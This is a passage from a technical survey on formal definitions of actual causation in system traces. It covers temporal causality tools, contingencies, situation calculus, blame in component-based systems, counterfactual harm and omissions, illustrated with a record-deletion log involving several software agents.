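Lewis gave the name "limit assumption" to the idea that nearest cases always exist, and rejected it. Coenen and colleagues made it true by adding conditions to the subset ordering, but these add to the formula for every input and slow down the computation. In 2023 Beutner and colleagues instead kept the simple ordering and tested whether a nearest run existed, at the cost of being unable to check some causes. (In a finished log with a fixed set of inputs the problem cannot arise, because there are only finitely many ways to change it.)

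Finkbeiner and colleagues changed the definition itself. On their version, a set C of input sequences is the cause of an effect on run π if:

- **SAT:** The inputs of π are in C, and every run with those inputs has the effect.
- **CF:** For every input sequence ρ outside C, the system has a run that is at least as near to π as ρ, has inputs outside C, and lacks the effect.
- **MIN:** No smaller set contained in C satisfies SAT and CF.

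The new definition requires that for every run without the property, there is a run without the property that is at least as near to the actual run and also lacks the effect. It therefore no longer matters that the nightly snapshots example has no nearest run. When nearest runs always exist and the actual inputs allow only one run, the new definition gives the same causes as the old one.

### The main theorem

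These conditions turn out to have a simple consequence. The cause consists of exactly those input sequences ρ for which every run of the system at least as near to π as ρ has the effect. In other words, it is the largest part of the effect that one cannot leave by moving nearer to what actually happened. The argument is short:

1. By CF, every sequence outside the cause has a run at least as near that lacks the effect.
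2. Suppose the cause also contained some sequences of this kind. Remove them all.
3. CF still holds, because each removed sequence has a run at least as near that lacks the effect, and the inputs of that run are now outside the set too.
4. SAT still holds, because the only runs as near to π as π itself have the same inputs, and they all have the effect.
5. The set is now smaller, which contradicts MIN. So the cause contains no such sequences.

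BASE shows what the theorem excludes. Suppose each agent can act only at its own step. The cause excludes the run where the operations agent does not delete and the cleanup agent does. The records are lost in that run, but in a nearer run neither agent deletes and the records survive. In the remaining runs, there is no snapshot and the operations agent deletes, whether or not the cleanup agent also deletes. The cause is therefore ¬S ∧ X A, which means that no snapshot is taken at step 0 and the operations agent deletes at step 1.

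It also follows that an effect has at most one cause on a given run, though that cause may describe several events. An effect has no cause if the same inputs could also have led to a run without it, because then no set satisfies SAT. Suppose the storage system carries out only nine in ten delete commands. On a night when the operations agent's command goes through, the loss has no cause under this definition, which is hard to accept.

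### From theorem to tool

The theorem gives a method for computing causes. It uses Büchi automata, which are finite machines that read an endless sequence and accept it if they pass through certain states infinitely often. Every LTL formula has such an automaton, and some properties that LTL cannot express have one too. Given an automaton for the effect, the method goes as follows:

1. Build the complement of this automaton, which accepts the runs without the effect.
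2. Combine it with an automaton for the similarity relation, which reads the actual run, a nearer run and a farther one side by side.
3. Combine the result with the system, so that the nearer run is one the system can produce. Then drop the nearer run from what the automaton reads, leaving only the condition that such a run exists.
4. Take the complement again and fix the actual run. The automaton now accepts exactly the input sequences with no effect-free run at least as near, and by the theorem these are the cause.

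Finkbeiner and colleagues built this method into a tool called CORP. One set of tests used arbiters, programs that grant clients access to a shared resource one at a time. In each of these tests, every client sent a request at every step, forever. Below, *r*₀ stands for a request from client 0 and *g*₀ for a grant to it.

| Arbiter | Effect | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Grants access in turn, ignoring requests | F *g*₀ | true (nothing in the inputs mattered) |
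| Favours one other client | G ¬*g*₀ | That client always requests |
| Grants only what clients have requested | F *g*₀ | F *r*₀ |
| Grants only what clients have requested | G F *g*₀ | G F *r*₀ |

The last two rows counter the objection about loops. One request was enough to get client 0 a grant eventually, but infinitely many grants required infinitely many requests.

CORP was much faster because it could use the simple subset ordering. With four clients and the arbiter that ignores requests, it took 0.11 seconds with this ordering but had not finished after 60 seconds with the more complicated one. In the hardest case, the last row of the table with four clients, it took 33 seconds and produced an automaton with 214 states. The automaton is equivalent to the short formula G F *r*₀, but the researchers had to guess that formula by hand, and the automaton alone would not explain much to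 an engineer.

A second test used circuits that a neural network had designed incorrectly. In one, CORP traced the failure to four input values across the first three steps, and changing any one of the four would have prevented the failure.

The researchers also compared CORP with CATS, a tool by Beutner and colleagues. CATS fills the gaps in a user-supplied template until it finds a cause, and is guaranteed to succeed only for effects whose only temporal operator is "next". On randomly generated systems, CATS could handle runs of length 2 but timed out on slightly longer ones, while CORP also handled runs of length 10. When the task was only to check a proposed cause, CORP took 0.11 seconds on each of six benchmarks, while CATS took between 0.72 and 22.84 seconds. This is surprising because CORP checks a proposed cause by computing the correct one from scratch and comparing the two.

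### How complicated can a cause be?

*Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) examines whether a cause is always the same kind of property as its effect, using a standard classification of temporal properties. It also establishes how large the automaton for the cause must be in the worst case. In the last column, *n* is the number of states in the system, and the figures are rates of growth, not exact sizes.

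| Kind of effect | Typical form | Is the cause always of the same kind? | Worst-case size of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | G *p* | Yes | 2ⁿ |
| Guarantee | F *p* | Yes | 2ⁿ |
| Obligation | Combinations of the two above | No | – |
| Recurrence | G F *p* | Yes | 3ⁿ |
| Persistence | F G *p* | No | 2 to the power *n* log *n* |
| Reactivity | Combinations of recurrence and persistence | Yes | 2 to the power *n* log *n* |

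The guarantee row shows how the positive results work. Suppose the effect is that some event eventually happens. If an input sequence belongs to the cause, the event happens in every run at least as near. Carelli and colleagues prove that there is then a single step by which the event has happened in all of these runs, even if there are infinitely many. A finite beginning of the sequence is therefore enough to show that it belongs to the cause, so the cause is a guarantee property too.

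The paper gives a counterexample showing that an obligation effect can have a cause that is not an obligation property. In the actual run, an input *a* is on at every step, and the effect is (G *a*) ∨ F(¬*a* ∧ X *a*): either *a* is always on, or at some point it is off and comes back on. The effect is absent only if *a* is on for a while, or not at all, and then off forever. Take any run in which *a* eventually goes off for good. Switching *a* on at every step before that point gives a run that is at least as close to the actual one and lacks the effect. The cause is therefore G F *a*, "*a* keeps coming on", which is not an obligation property.

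For a finished log, an earlier result by Beutner and colleagues is more useful. If "next" is the only temporal operator in the effect and occurs *n* times, the cause can be written as a formula that uses "next" at most *n* times. The cause therefore describes nothing later than the effect. The loss at step 3 is X X X L, and its cause in BASE, ¬S ∧ X A, describes only steps 0 and 1.

The size of the cause can also grow doubly exponentially with the size of the effect, roughly as 2 to the power 2ᵐ for an effect automaton with *m* states. No algorithm can always avoid this growth, because for some effects every automaton for the cause is that large. In practice the system is usually much bigger than the effect, so growth with the size of the system matters more. Carelli and colleagues improve the general method slightly for safety, guarantee and recurrence effects.

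### The cause in PREEMPTION

PREEMPTION has eight possible input sequences if each agent can act only at its own step. The table lists them by how they differ from the actual sequence. The last column allows contingencies, explained below.

| Inputs changed | S, A, B | Records lost? | In the cause? | In the cause with contingencies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
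| A | 0, 0, 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| A and B | 0, 0, 0 | No | No | No |
| S | 1, 1, 1 | No | No | No |
| S and B | 1, 1, 0 | No | No | No |
| S and A | 1, 0, 1 | No | No | No |
| S, A and B | 1, 0, 0 | No | No | No |

Without contingencies, the cause consists of the first three rows. As a formula, it is

¬S ∧ (X A ∨ X X B)

or "no snapshot at step 0, and a deletion by the operations agent at step 1 or by the cleanup agent at step 2". This treats the two agents alike, although only the operations agent's command removed anything. The but-for test had the same trouble, because the smallest change to the commands that saves the records is to remove both.

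The formula does depend on the system, as it should. In the earlier example with a second storage system, the operations agent's command reaches only a stale copy, so the cause is ¬S ∧ X X B even though the log is identical. The definition therefore gives the right answer when one of the commands could not have done any harm, but not when one command took effect before the other.

### Adding contingencies

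Halpern's 2015 definition singles out the operations agent by holding HB at its actual value of 0. Coenen and colleagues adapted this idea to systems with states. *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations* points out that most earlier work on causes in traces left out contingencies and so could not find the actual causes.

Resets can be added by making a copy of the system for each step of the log. A run passes from one copy to the next. At each step, it can either continue as the system normally would, or reset some of its outputs to their values at that point in the log and continue from the state with those outputs. An endless run goes through the copies for the beginning once, then repeats those for the loop. A run now counts as avoiding the effect if it does so with the help of some of these resets.

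Suppose the outputs include HA and HB. In the third row of the table, the operations agent holds back and the cleanup agent's command removes the records. Resetting HB to 0, its actual value, returns the system to a state in which the records still exist, and the audit finds them, so this row is no longer part of the cause. The second row remains because, without the cleanup agent's command, every output is the same as in the log, so resetting them changes nothing. The cause is now ¬S ∧ X A, as in BASE, and no longer includes the cleanup agent.

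For a finished log whose inputs are each on or off, one can work out Halpern's causes by writing this formula as briefly as possible as clauses joined by "and", where each clause is a single input value or several joined by "or". Making the formula false requires changing every input in at least one clause, so the inputs in each clause are a smallest set whose change avoids the loss, with contingencies if needed. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, that set is a cause. In PREEMPTION, the clauses ¬S and X A give two separate causes, S = 0 and A = 1. In OVERDETERMINATION, contingencies do not help and the formula is ¬S ∧ X(A ∨ B). Its second clause gives the pair A = 1 and B = 1, which is the cause under Halpern's definition.

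The two definitions still differ in several ways:

- Temporal causality combines the missing snapshot and the deletion into one cause. It does not directly answer the question "did the operations agent's command cause the loss?"
- Where Halpern's definition gives a pair of events joined by "and", the temporal cause has "or". It describes what had to be true for the loss to occur, whereas the pair lists what one would have to change to avoid it.
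- HA = 1 is also a cause of the loss on Halpern's definition, but it cannot be part of a temporal cause because HA is an output.
- Holding a variable fixed in a causal model affects only that variable and what depends on it. Resetting an output moves the whole system to another state. If two states have the same outputs, it is unclear which one to move to, so Finkbeiner and colleagues warn that contingencies give meaningful results only if every state has different outputs. CORP lets the user turn them off.

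The choice of outputs matters as much as the choice of variables does in a causal model. If the only intermediate output shows whether the records still exist, its value in the actual run was already "no" after step 1. Resetting it to that value cannot save the records from the cleanup agent, so the cause is again a deletion by either agent.

### Causes that are delays

In many systems, how long an agent waited matters as well as what it did. *Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations* (Finkbeiner, Jahn and Siber, 2024) looks for causes in systems with clocks. Metric interval temporal logic (MITL) extends LTL by allowing time limits on its operators, such as "within five seconds". A run is a series of delays and actions, and either can be a cause.

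The main example has two identical components that must never be in a critical state together. Each component enters this state and, exactly three time units later, leaves it by the same action. The first component enters at time 1 and the second at time 2, which breaks the rule. The method finds four causes: each component's failure to wait longer, and each component's entry.

One of the four causes, the first component's entry into the critical state, requires a contingency. If the component skips that entry, the action that actually took it out of the critical state at time 4 takes it into that state instead, while the second component is still there. The but-for test therefore finds the entry only in pairs with other events. A contingency lets the later action lead out of the critical state, as it actually did, and the entry alone becomes a cause. Because the components share clocks,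 the method also allows contingencies that reset the clocks to their actual values.

The researchers tested the method on variants of this example and on Fischer's protocol, a standard test case for real-time systems. The runs had 11 to 20 events, and the causes contained between one and about three events on average. Finding all the causes took from 2 seconds to about 25 minutes. Using contingencies produced smaller causes in the first example, but on Fischer's protocol it left the causes unchanged and took several times as long. It would therefore make sense to compute but-for causes first and refine them afterwards, as the researchers suggest.

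This method also treats chance differently than CORP's definition does. If the same actions and delays could have led to a run without the effect, the cause is the empty set, meaning that nothing had to change for the effect to be avoided. That is more informative than finding no cause. But the causes are again finite sets of events, and the researchers leave causes expressed as real-time formulas to future work.

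Delays would often matter in a log like the one in the deletion example. Suppose the operations agent had deleted the records at 02:00 and the backup agent had taken its snapshot at 02:05. The loss would have two further causes, since the records would have survived if the backup agent had run six minutes earlier or the operations agent had waited six minutes longer.

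## What replaces an action taken out of the trace?

Every test so far has removed an agent's action from the trace and checked whether the outcome still occurs. But setting A ← 0 removes the operations agent's delete command from step 1 without specifying what the agent does instead. It might do nothing, follow a rule it had ignored, or destroy the records in some other way. The other agents might also react to the change.

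This matters even in BASE, where only the operations agent deletes.

| What happens instead of the deletion | Are the records lost? | Does the loss depend on the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does nothing | No | Yes |
| It obeys a rule against deleting without a snapshot, and holds back | No | Yes |
| It obeys an order to delete the records that night | Yes | No |
| It overwrites the records with blank ones | Yes | No |
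| It does nothing, and the cleanup agent deletes any records it still finds at step 2 | Yes | No |

The Halpern-Pearl definitions require only one alternative that prevents the outcome. If the agent could have deleted the records, overwritten them or done nothing, the deletion is a cause because doing nothing would have saved them. The definitions also handle the last row. The cleanup agent deleted nothing, so we can hold B at 0 while removing the operations agent's command, and the records survive. The drawback is that an unlikely option counts as much as a likely one, as with the bomb and its 100-digit code, so a modeller who lists more options will find more causes. Other theories fix the alternative in advance.

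### Doing nothing

The situation calculus is a logical language for describing how actions change the world. A situation is a history consisting of an initial state and the actions performed since. Axioms specify when each action is possible and which actions change each fact, so they serve much the same purpose as the equations of a causal model.

In 2018 Vitaliy Batusov and Mikhail Soutchanski used this language to define the cause of an effect that was false at the start of a trace and true at the end. In later versions of their definition, the primary cause is the action that made the effect true, provided that no later action made it false again. If the effect in PREEMPTION is that the live records are gone and no snapshot exists, the operations agent's command makes it true and is therefore the primary cause. In the storage system where that command reaches only a stale copy, the cleanup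 agent's command makes the effect true one step later and is the primary cause.

Earlier actions also count as causes if they made the primary cause possible or effective. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) illustrates this with a power plant whose cooling system fails, is repaired, and fails again. The second failure is the primary cause of the system being out of order at the end. The repair is an indirect cause because a system that is already out of order cannot fail. The first failure is also an indirect cause because it made the repair possible. It is hard to accept the repair as a cause, since without it the cooling system would have been out of order from the first failure onward.

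The definition of a primary cause does not mention what would have happened otherwise. To connect it with counterfactuals, Khan and colleagues use a null action, which is always possible and changes nothing. Their procedure works as follows on PREEMPTION:

1. The operations agent's command is the primary cause. Replace it with a null action.
2. The cleanup agent's command now removes the records, which makes it the new primary cause. Replace it too.
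3. No primary cause remains, and the records survive.

Khan and colleagues prove that this procedure always ends with either the effect disappearing or the altered sequence of actions becoming impossible, unless some condition that could produce the effect already held at the start. They add that this result does not prove their definition correct, because it would also hold if the cause were defined as the last non-null action in the trace. In PREEMPTION, for example, starting with either agent's command leads to the same trace with both deletions gone, so the procedure does not distinguish between the agents. The earlier step of finding when the effect became true identifies the operations agent as the cause.

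The same paper extends the definition to quantities that change continuously. In its main example, the core of a nuclear plant starts at −50 degrees. A pipe ruptures at 5 seconds, and the core warms by 35 degrees a second. The cooling system fails at 15 seconds, which raises the rate to 100 degrees a second. Someone measures the radiation at 20 seconds, the core reaches 1,000 degrees at 22 seconds, and the pipe is repaired at 26 seconds. The measurement is the last action before the core reaches 1,000 degrees, but it has no effect on the temperature. The primary cause is the cooling failure, because it started the phase of heating in which the core reached 1,000 degrees. If a null action replaces the cooling failure, the core reaches only 685 degrees by the time of the repair.

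The rupture is not a primary cause, although without it the core would have reached only 555 degrees by then. The paper leaves indirect causes of continuous effects to future work. A preempted cause can also come before the actual one. If the repair in this example had come at 40 seconds, the rupture alone would have heated the core to 1,000 degrees by 35 seconds. Replacing the cooling failure would then make the rupture the new primary cause, and the procedure would have to replace the rupture as well.

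Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, remove actions without putting anything in their place. They cut an opening stretch from the trace, and skip any later action that has become impossible. The cause is the shortest opening stretch that meets two conditions:

- The effect holds at the end of the stretch and from then on.
- The actions that remain after the cut do not produce the effect.

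In PREEMPTION, if we cut only the operations agent's command, the cleanup agent's command still destroys the records. The stretch must therefore include both commands, which makes the cleanup agent's command part of the cause even though it removed nothing. Liu and Belle admit that some readers will find such results counterintuitive, and compare them to Halpern's modified definition, which can make two events jointly a cause. But once the model includes HA and HB, that definition identifies only the operations agent's command as the cause.

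The method can also include part of a preempted process in the cause. Suppose a robot picks up a fragile object and drops it, which breaks it. The robot then picks up a second object, cools it until it is brittle, and drops that too. For the effect "at least one object is broken", the cause consists of the first three actions. The third action, picking up the second object, is included because removing it is enough to stop the rest of the process: the robot could not have cooled or dropped the second object without first picking it up.

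Both methods treat inaction as having no effect. Khan and colleagues leave it to the modeller to ensure that this is true of the null action, which may be difficult in a system of software agents. For example, if the operations agent fails to send an expected command, a supervisor program may time out and send the command itself.

### Doing what was prescribed

The natural replacement for an action is often what the component should have done. *Counterfactual Causality from First Principles?* (Gössler, Sokolsky and Stefani, 2017) describes a patient who receives an overdose from a pain medication pump. The pump may have run slightly faster than its programmed rate. To find out whether this caused the overdose, we should compare the actual rate with the programmed rate. If we compared it with a pump that delivers nothing, even a pump that worked correctly would count as a cause.

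Gössler and Le Métayer developed this idea in *A General Trace-Based Framework of Logical Causality* and then in *A general framework for blaming in component-based systems*. They start from a single trace in which the system broke a safety rule, and ask what would have happened if a given component had behaved correctly. The investigator needs a specification of each component's correct behaviour, but does not need to know how the components work inside.

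Gössler and Aştefănoaei (2014), in *Blaming in Component-Based Real-Time Systems*, give a version for systems with clocks:

1. Choose the component or group of components to test.
2. Find the longest opening part of each suspect's trace that meets its specification, and discard the rest.
3. Discard whatever the other components could not have done once the suspects behave correctly.
4. Consider all the ways the run could continue from there. The suspects must follow their specifications, and so must every other component that has not already broken its own.
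5. If the system obeys the safety rule in all of these runs, the suspects' faults caused the violation.

Suppose the specifications in PREEMPTION forbid the operations agent and the cleanup agent to delete records unless a snapshot exists. If only the operations agent is corrected, it holds back at step 1, but the cleanup agent runs on a timer and still sends its forbidden command at step 2, which the storage system correctly carries out. The operations agent alone is therefore not to blame, and neither is the cleanup agent alone. Tested as a group, they are to blame, because the records survive if both obey the rule. Gössler and Aştefănoaei mention that testing groups is useful when one company supplied several components, but the result doesn't help if two companies supplied the two agents and each blames the other.

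The verdict on the backup agent depends only on its specification. If the agent was required to take a snapshot at step 0, correcting its behavior saves the records and the agent is to blame, but if it had no such duty, there is nothing to correct. For the same reason, an agent that destroys records exactly as instructed can never be a cause under this method. The method suits a dispute over whether a supplier delivered what it promised, but it is a poor test of causation in general, because deleting records destroys them even when the agent was instructed to do it.

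### What happens to everyone else?

A simpler method, correcting one component's trace and leaving the others as recorded, can miss causes. Suppose the operations agent wrongly tells the cleanup agent that the records have expired, and the cleanup agent deletes them, as its instructions require for expired records. If we remove the false message but keep the recorded deletion, the records are still lost, so the operations agent's fault seems to have made no difference.

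Gössler and Aştefănoaei worry more about the opposite error, blaming components that did no harm. In their example, three processes share a resource that only one may use at a time. The first must take it within 1 time unit, the second after 3 to 4 units, and the third after at least 7. Each may keep it for at most 1 unit. In the recorded run, the first process takes the resource at time 1. The second takes it at time 2, just before the first releases it, which breaks the one-at-a-time rule. The third also takes it too early, at time 6, but no other process is using it then.

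Suppose we correct only the third process, so that it waits until time 7. The resource's trace still records an access at time 6, and no possible run of the system contains both traces. Under the test, the third process is to blame if the rule holds in every alternative run. There are no alternative runs, so this condition is met automatically, even though the process had nothing to do with the violation.

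Gössler and Le Métayer's earlier method avoided this by also replacing everything that the suspect's fault could have influenced. But according to Gössler and Aştefănoaei, it overestimates this influence in real-time systems, where the passage of time links all the components. It therefore also replaces other components' independent faults, and attributes the violations those faults caused to the suspect. Gössler and Aştefănoaei's method, in step 3 above, keeps as much of each recorded trace as remains possible. When they correct the third process, the clash between the first two remains, so the third is not a cause. When they correct the second, it takes the resource after the first has released it, and the violation disappears.

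Other replies concern how to build the alternative run. Wang, Sokolsky and colleagues (2015) show that the analysis becomes more precise if investigators can emulate the components instead of relying on their specifications, because a specification may permit many responses to a changed message and emulation can show which one the component would have given. Gössler and colleagues object more broadly that researchers keep adjusting their definitions to fit a few textbook examples. They want to settle general requirements first, such as that logically equivalent models should yield the same causes. *Causality analysis and fault ascription in component-based systems* (2020) follows this approach, listing formal properties that any method of building alternative runs should have.

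These replies apply to components that respond in known ways. If an agent's response depends on a strategy nobody has observed, there may be no specification to consult and nothing to emulate. A later section discusses this problem.

### Keeping the suspects and replacing the others

The reverse procedure keeps the suspects' behaviour and replaces everyone else's. *Programs as Actual Causes*, one version of Datta and colleagues' work, does this with prescribed programs. It first checks that the violation disappears when every agent follows its prescribed program. Then, among the programs that actually ran, it looks for a smallest set that still produces the violation when prescribed programs replace all the others. The programs in the set must interact as they did in the log, and any program that exchanged messages with a member of the set must also belong to it.

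In the later version, Datta and colleagues look for individual actions instead of whole programs, and no longer use prescribed behaviour in the definition. They work in two phases:

1. **Find enough of the log.** Take the opening part of each agent's log, and shorten these parts as far as possible while every run that contains them still has the violation. The result is called a Lamport cause, after the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, whose notion of order between messages it uses.
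2. **Remove what only kept the programs running.** Replace actions with steps that have no effect except to return an arbitrary value, so that the program can continue. A smallest set of remaining actions that guarantees the violation, whatever those values are, is an actual cause.

A four-line program shows the difference between the phases. It sets *x* to 1, *y* to 2 and *z* to 3, and then sends *x*, which breaks a rule against sending the number 1. The first phase keeps all four lines, because the program cannot reach the last without running the others. The second phase keeps only the lines that set and send *x*.

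The method gives the right answer in PREEMPTION if the log also records the storage system's steps. The first phase stops once the storage system has carried out the operations agent's command, because by then the loss has occurred. The cleanup agent's command comes later, so it is excluded. The second phase keeps the operations agent's command and the storage system's handling of it.

Datta and colleagues prove that both phases always find at least one cause when the violated rule meets two conditions. It must be a safety rule, meaning that any violation shows up after finitely many steps and nothing later can undo it. It must also be insensitive to the order of actions that no chain of messages connects. The proof of the first part is short:

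1. Because the rule is a safety rule, some finite beginning of the run already guarantees the violation.
2. Any other run that contains the same opening actions of each agent can be reordered so that it starts with this beginning.
3. The reordered run has the violation, and since order does not matter to the rule, so does the original.
4. This beginning is therefore enough for the violation, and one can shorten it until nothing more can go.

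For the second phase, the Lamport cause is enough, so there is always a set to reduce. The theorem guarantees that an answer exists, but not that it is intuitively right. It also doesn't cover violations that consist of two unconnected actions happening in the wrong order, although an investigator might well want to know the cause of such a race.

This kind of cause can include the actions of someone who followed the prescribed program throughout, such as the user in the notary case. An adversary posing as the server sends the user a false key, which the user accepts because three notaries vouch for it. The user replies with a password, and the adversary uses it to enter the account. The user's actions are part of the cause because the adversary's and the notaries' actions would not have been enough without them. Datta and colleagues treat blame as a separate question, to settle once the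 causes are known.

According to *Sufficient and necessary causation are dual* (Künnemann, 2017), security researchers took inspiration from definitions of necessary causes but formalized sufficient ones. Correcting a suspect's behaviour tests whether its fault was necessary for the violation, while keeping that behaviour and replacing everyone else's tests whether it was sufficient.

### Comparing with a stated default

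Some agents have no instructions that cover the case, and for some of them "doing nothing" has no clear meaning. For example, a car moving at speed will hit whatever is in front of it if its software does nothing. Definitions of harm deal with this by explicitly including the standard of comparison.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual Harm*, compare an action with a default action that the analyst chooses. Let *a* be the action taken, *y* the outcome, *ā* the default action and *U* a measure of how good a result is. Leaving out background conditions, the harm done is

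Σ P(*y*\* would have followed *ā*, given that *y* followed *a*) × max(0, U(*ā*, *y*\*) − U(*a*, *y*)),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes *y*\* that the default might have had. In words, it is the expected amount by which the person would have been better off under the default, without subtracting any cases where the person would have been worse off.

Their example is a disease that half of untreated patients survive. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%. If the default is no treatment, the first treatment harms nobody, while the second harms 10% of patients, because half of the 20% it kills would have survived untreated. The survival rate alone doesn't show this difference.

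Suppose the records in BASE are worth 100 units to a customer. The operations agent's deletion did 100 units of harm if the default is to do nothing, and none if the default is to delete the records by some other means. In PREEMPTION, the deletion did no harm even if the default is to do nothing, because the cleanup agent would have destroyed the records anyway. This basic measure therefore fails on preemption, as the but-for test does.

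Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, close this gap by building on Halpern's modified definition of causation. Their default is a level of wellbeing, not an action. An action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- The person ends up below the default level.
- The action, as opposed to some alternative, caused the actual outcome as opposed to a better one.

The second condition makes causation contrastive. In BASE, deleting the records rather than doing nothing caused their loss, but deleting them rather than overwriting them did not. In PREEMPTION, we can again hold HB at 0, so the operations agent's deletion caused the loss and harmed the customer, provided that the default is for customers to keep their records.

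In their leading example, an autonomous car encounters a stationary car on a highway and steers into the safety fence, injuring its passenger. Suppose hitting the stationary car would have injured the passenger more badly, but handing over control would have let the passenger steer around it unhurt.

| Alternatives considered | Default level for the passenger | Did the car harm the passenger? |
|---|---|---|
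| Hit the stationary car | Unhurt | No, because the only alternative was worse |
| Hit the stationary car, or hand over control | Unhurt | Yes, because handing over would have avoided the injury |
| Hit the stationary car, or hand over control | No better than the actual injury | No, because the passenger did not fall below the default |

The definition cannot settle whether the passenger had time to take over or how safe passengers are entitled to be. But someone who disputes the verdict has to challenge one of these two points, which is more useful than arguing about what "had the car not swerved" means.

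### When a rerun could end differently

Even a fully specified alternative may have more than one possible result. The previous section described a storage system that carries out only nine in ten delete commands, where nothing counts as a cause under the temporal definition. An agent built on a language model may also act differently when someone reruns the same step.

Beckers handles chance by letting an equation return a set of possible values instead of one. For the unreliable storage system, the equations become:

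- HA is 0 if A = 0, and may be 0 or 1 if A = 1.
- HB is 0 if B = 0 or HA = 1, and otherwise may be 0 or 1.
- L = (HA ∨ HB) ∧ ¬S, as before.

Counterfactual dependence can then be strong, meaning that a different action would certainly have changed the outcome, or weak, meaning that it might have. Beckers adopts the weak form, reasoning that an outcome depends on an action if intervening on the action could change the outcome. The two forms are equivalent in models without chance.

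In BASE, the change from "would" to "might" makes no difference, because without the operations agent's command HA is certainly 0 and the records certainly survive. It does matter in PREEMPTION when both agents issue their commands and the operations agent's goes through. Without that command, the cleanup agent's might have failed, so the records might have survived. The loss therefore depends on the operations agent's command in the weak sense, and we can show this without holding HB fixed or simplifying the model as in Beckers's definition of an actual cause.

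This works only because Beckers keeps the chance result that actually occurred whenever an equation's inputs stay the same. The table shows why this rule is necessary.

| Change | Are observed results kept where inputs stay the same? | HA | HB | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ← 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 or 1 | Might survive |
| B ← 0 | Yes | 1 | 0 | Lost |
| B ← 0 | No | 0 or 1 | 0 | Might survive |

Removing the cleanup agent's command leaves the input to HA unchanged, so HA stays at 1 and the records are still lost. Without the rule, the operations agent's command might fail in the rerun, and the cleanup agent's command would wrongly count as a cause. Any unrelated action, such as another agent's reply to a customer's email, would also count as a cause, because the records might survive a rerun without it.

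The weak form, however, treats a remote possibility the same as a likely one. Even if the storage system failed only once in a million commands, the records might have survived without the operations agent's command, so the loss would still depend on it. A measure weighted by probability, like the one Richens and colleagues propose, would put the expected difference at one millionth of the records' value.

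"Might" has a different meaning when the investigator does not know how chance turned out in the actual run. In *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains*, Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv (2025) divide each action into the agent's choice and the environment's reaction, and the log records only the choices. An action certainly causes an effect if it is a cause in every run that fits the log and contains the effect, and possibly causes it if it is a cause in at least one such run.

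In their example, a robot sends a message, then moves through two risky locations to a safe one, and ends up vulnerable to attack. Entering each risky location may or may not make the robot vulnerable, so there are four possible runs, and it becomes vulnerable in three of them. The move to the first risky location is a cause in all three, either because it made the robot vulnerable or because it brought the robot within reach of the second location, so it certainly causes the vulnerability. The move to the second location is a cause in only one run, so it possibly causes the vulnerability. The message and the final move are not causes in any run.

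"Certainly" here covers only the runs in which the robot becomes vulnerable, because the investigator already knows that it did. The fourth run, in which the robot passes through both locations unharmed, therefore does not count, even though it shows that the outcome was not bound to happen. The number of runs can double with every uncertain action, so Khan and colleagues also give a method that avoids listing them all. It works backwards through the actions and turns a question about the end of the trace into one about the initial state.

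Suppose both agents in the deletion log send their commands to the unreliable storage system, and the log does not record which command went through. In some runs that end in a loss, the operations agent's command succeeded. In others, it failed and the cleanup agent's succeeded. Either command may therefore have caused the loss, but we can't be certain that either one did. An entry recording the number of records removed would show which command was the cause. A rerun would not, because the storage system might respond differently the second time.

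## When does not acting count as a cause?

In BASE the cleanup agent never acts, so the equation for the loss reduces to L = A ∧ ¬S, with A = 1 and S = 0. We saw that the deletion is a but-for cause of the loss. The missing snapshot is one too, because setting S ← 1 gives L = 1 ∧ ¬1 = 0. Every version of the Halpern-Pearl definition therefore counts both as actual causes. Hitchcock's *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (2007) describes a murder with the same equation. An assassin poisons someone's coffee, a bodyguard holding an antidote does not use it, and the victim dies. The death depends on the bodyguard's inaction just as it depends on the poison.

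Counting omissions as causes seems less acceptable when there are many of them. Suppose ten agents have permission to take a snapshot, so that L = A ∧ ¬S₁ ∧ ¬S₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬S₁₀. Any one of them could have saved the records, so each of the ten omissions is a but-for cause. This includes the omission by the agent that answers customers' email as well as the one by the backup agent. Chockler and Halpern's measure doesn't divide responsibility among the agents. It gives each omission a degree of responsibility of 1, the same as the deletion, because the loss depends on each omission without any contingency.

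Philosophers usually illustrate this problem with unwatered plants. In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) describe a homeowner who goes on holiday in hot weather. A neighbour does not water the flowers, and they die. If the neighbour had promised to water them, it is natural to say that the neglect killed them. But the flowers would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered them, a comparison that Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, credits to the philosopher Peter Menzies. Beebee (2004) extends the point beyond people, noting that some orchids would also have survived if a cow had wandered into the house and flicked a glass of water over them with its tail.

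A definition of causation that uses only the equations and the actual values must treat all ten agents alike, because swapping any two of them leaves the equation and the values unchanged. Blaming the backup agent but not the email agent therefore requires something beyond the equations and values.

### Finding an omission in a log

Bernstein's *Omissions as Possibilities* separates what an omission is from whether omissions cause anything and which ones we pick out. With a trace, we have to start with what an omission is. The example log has the entry "No snapshot", but a real system would rarely write one like it, because logs record the calls that agents make. In the logical version of the log, S is false at step 0 only because somebody had already put S on the list of atoms. Halpern and Hitchcock note that a model with no variable for unattended campfires cannot count a campfire as the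 cause of a forest fire. An analyst can at least get ideas from the log about which variables to add for actions, but has to think of the variables for omissions without that help.

The analyst must first decide which actions were available. The backup agent could have taken a snapshot, but perhaps it could also have locked the records or alerted an engineer. Each available action it didn't take is another omission to consider.

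The time window also matters. A snapshot at step 0 would have saved the records, but one at step 2 would have copied nothing. The formula F S is true if the agent took a snapshot at any point in the run, so an analyst who relies only on it would excuse an agent that took one after the records were gone.

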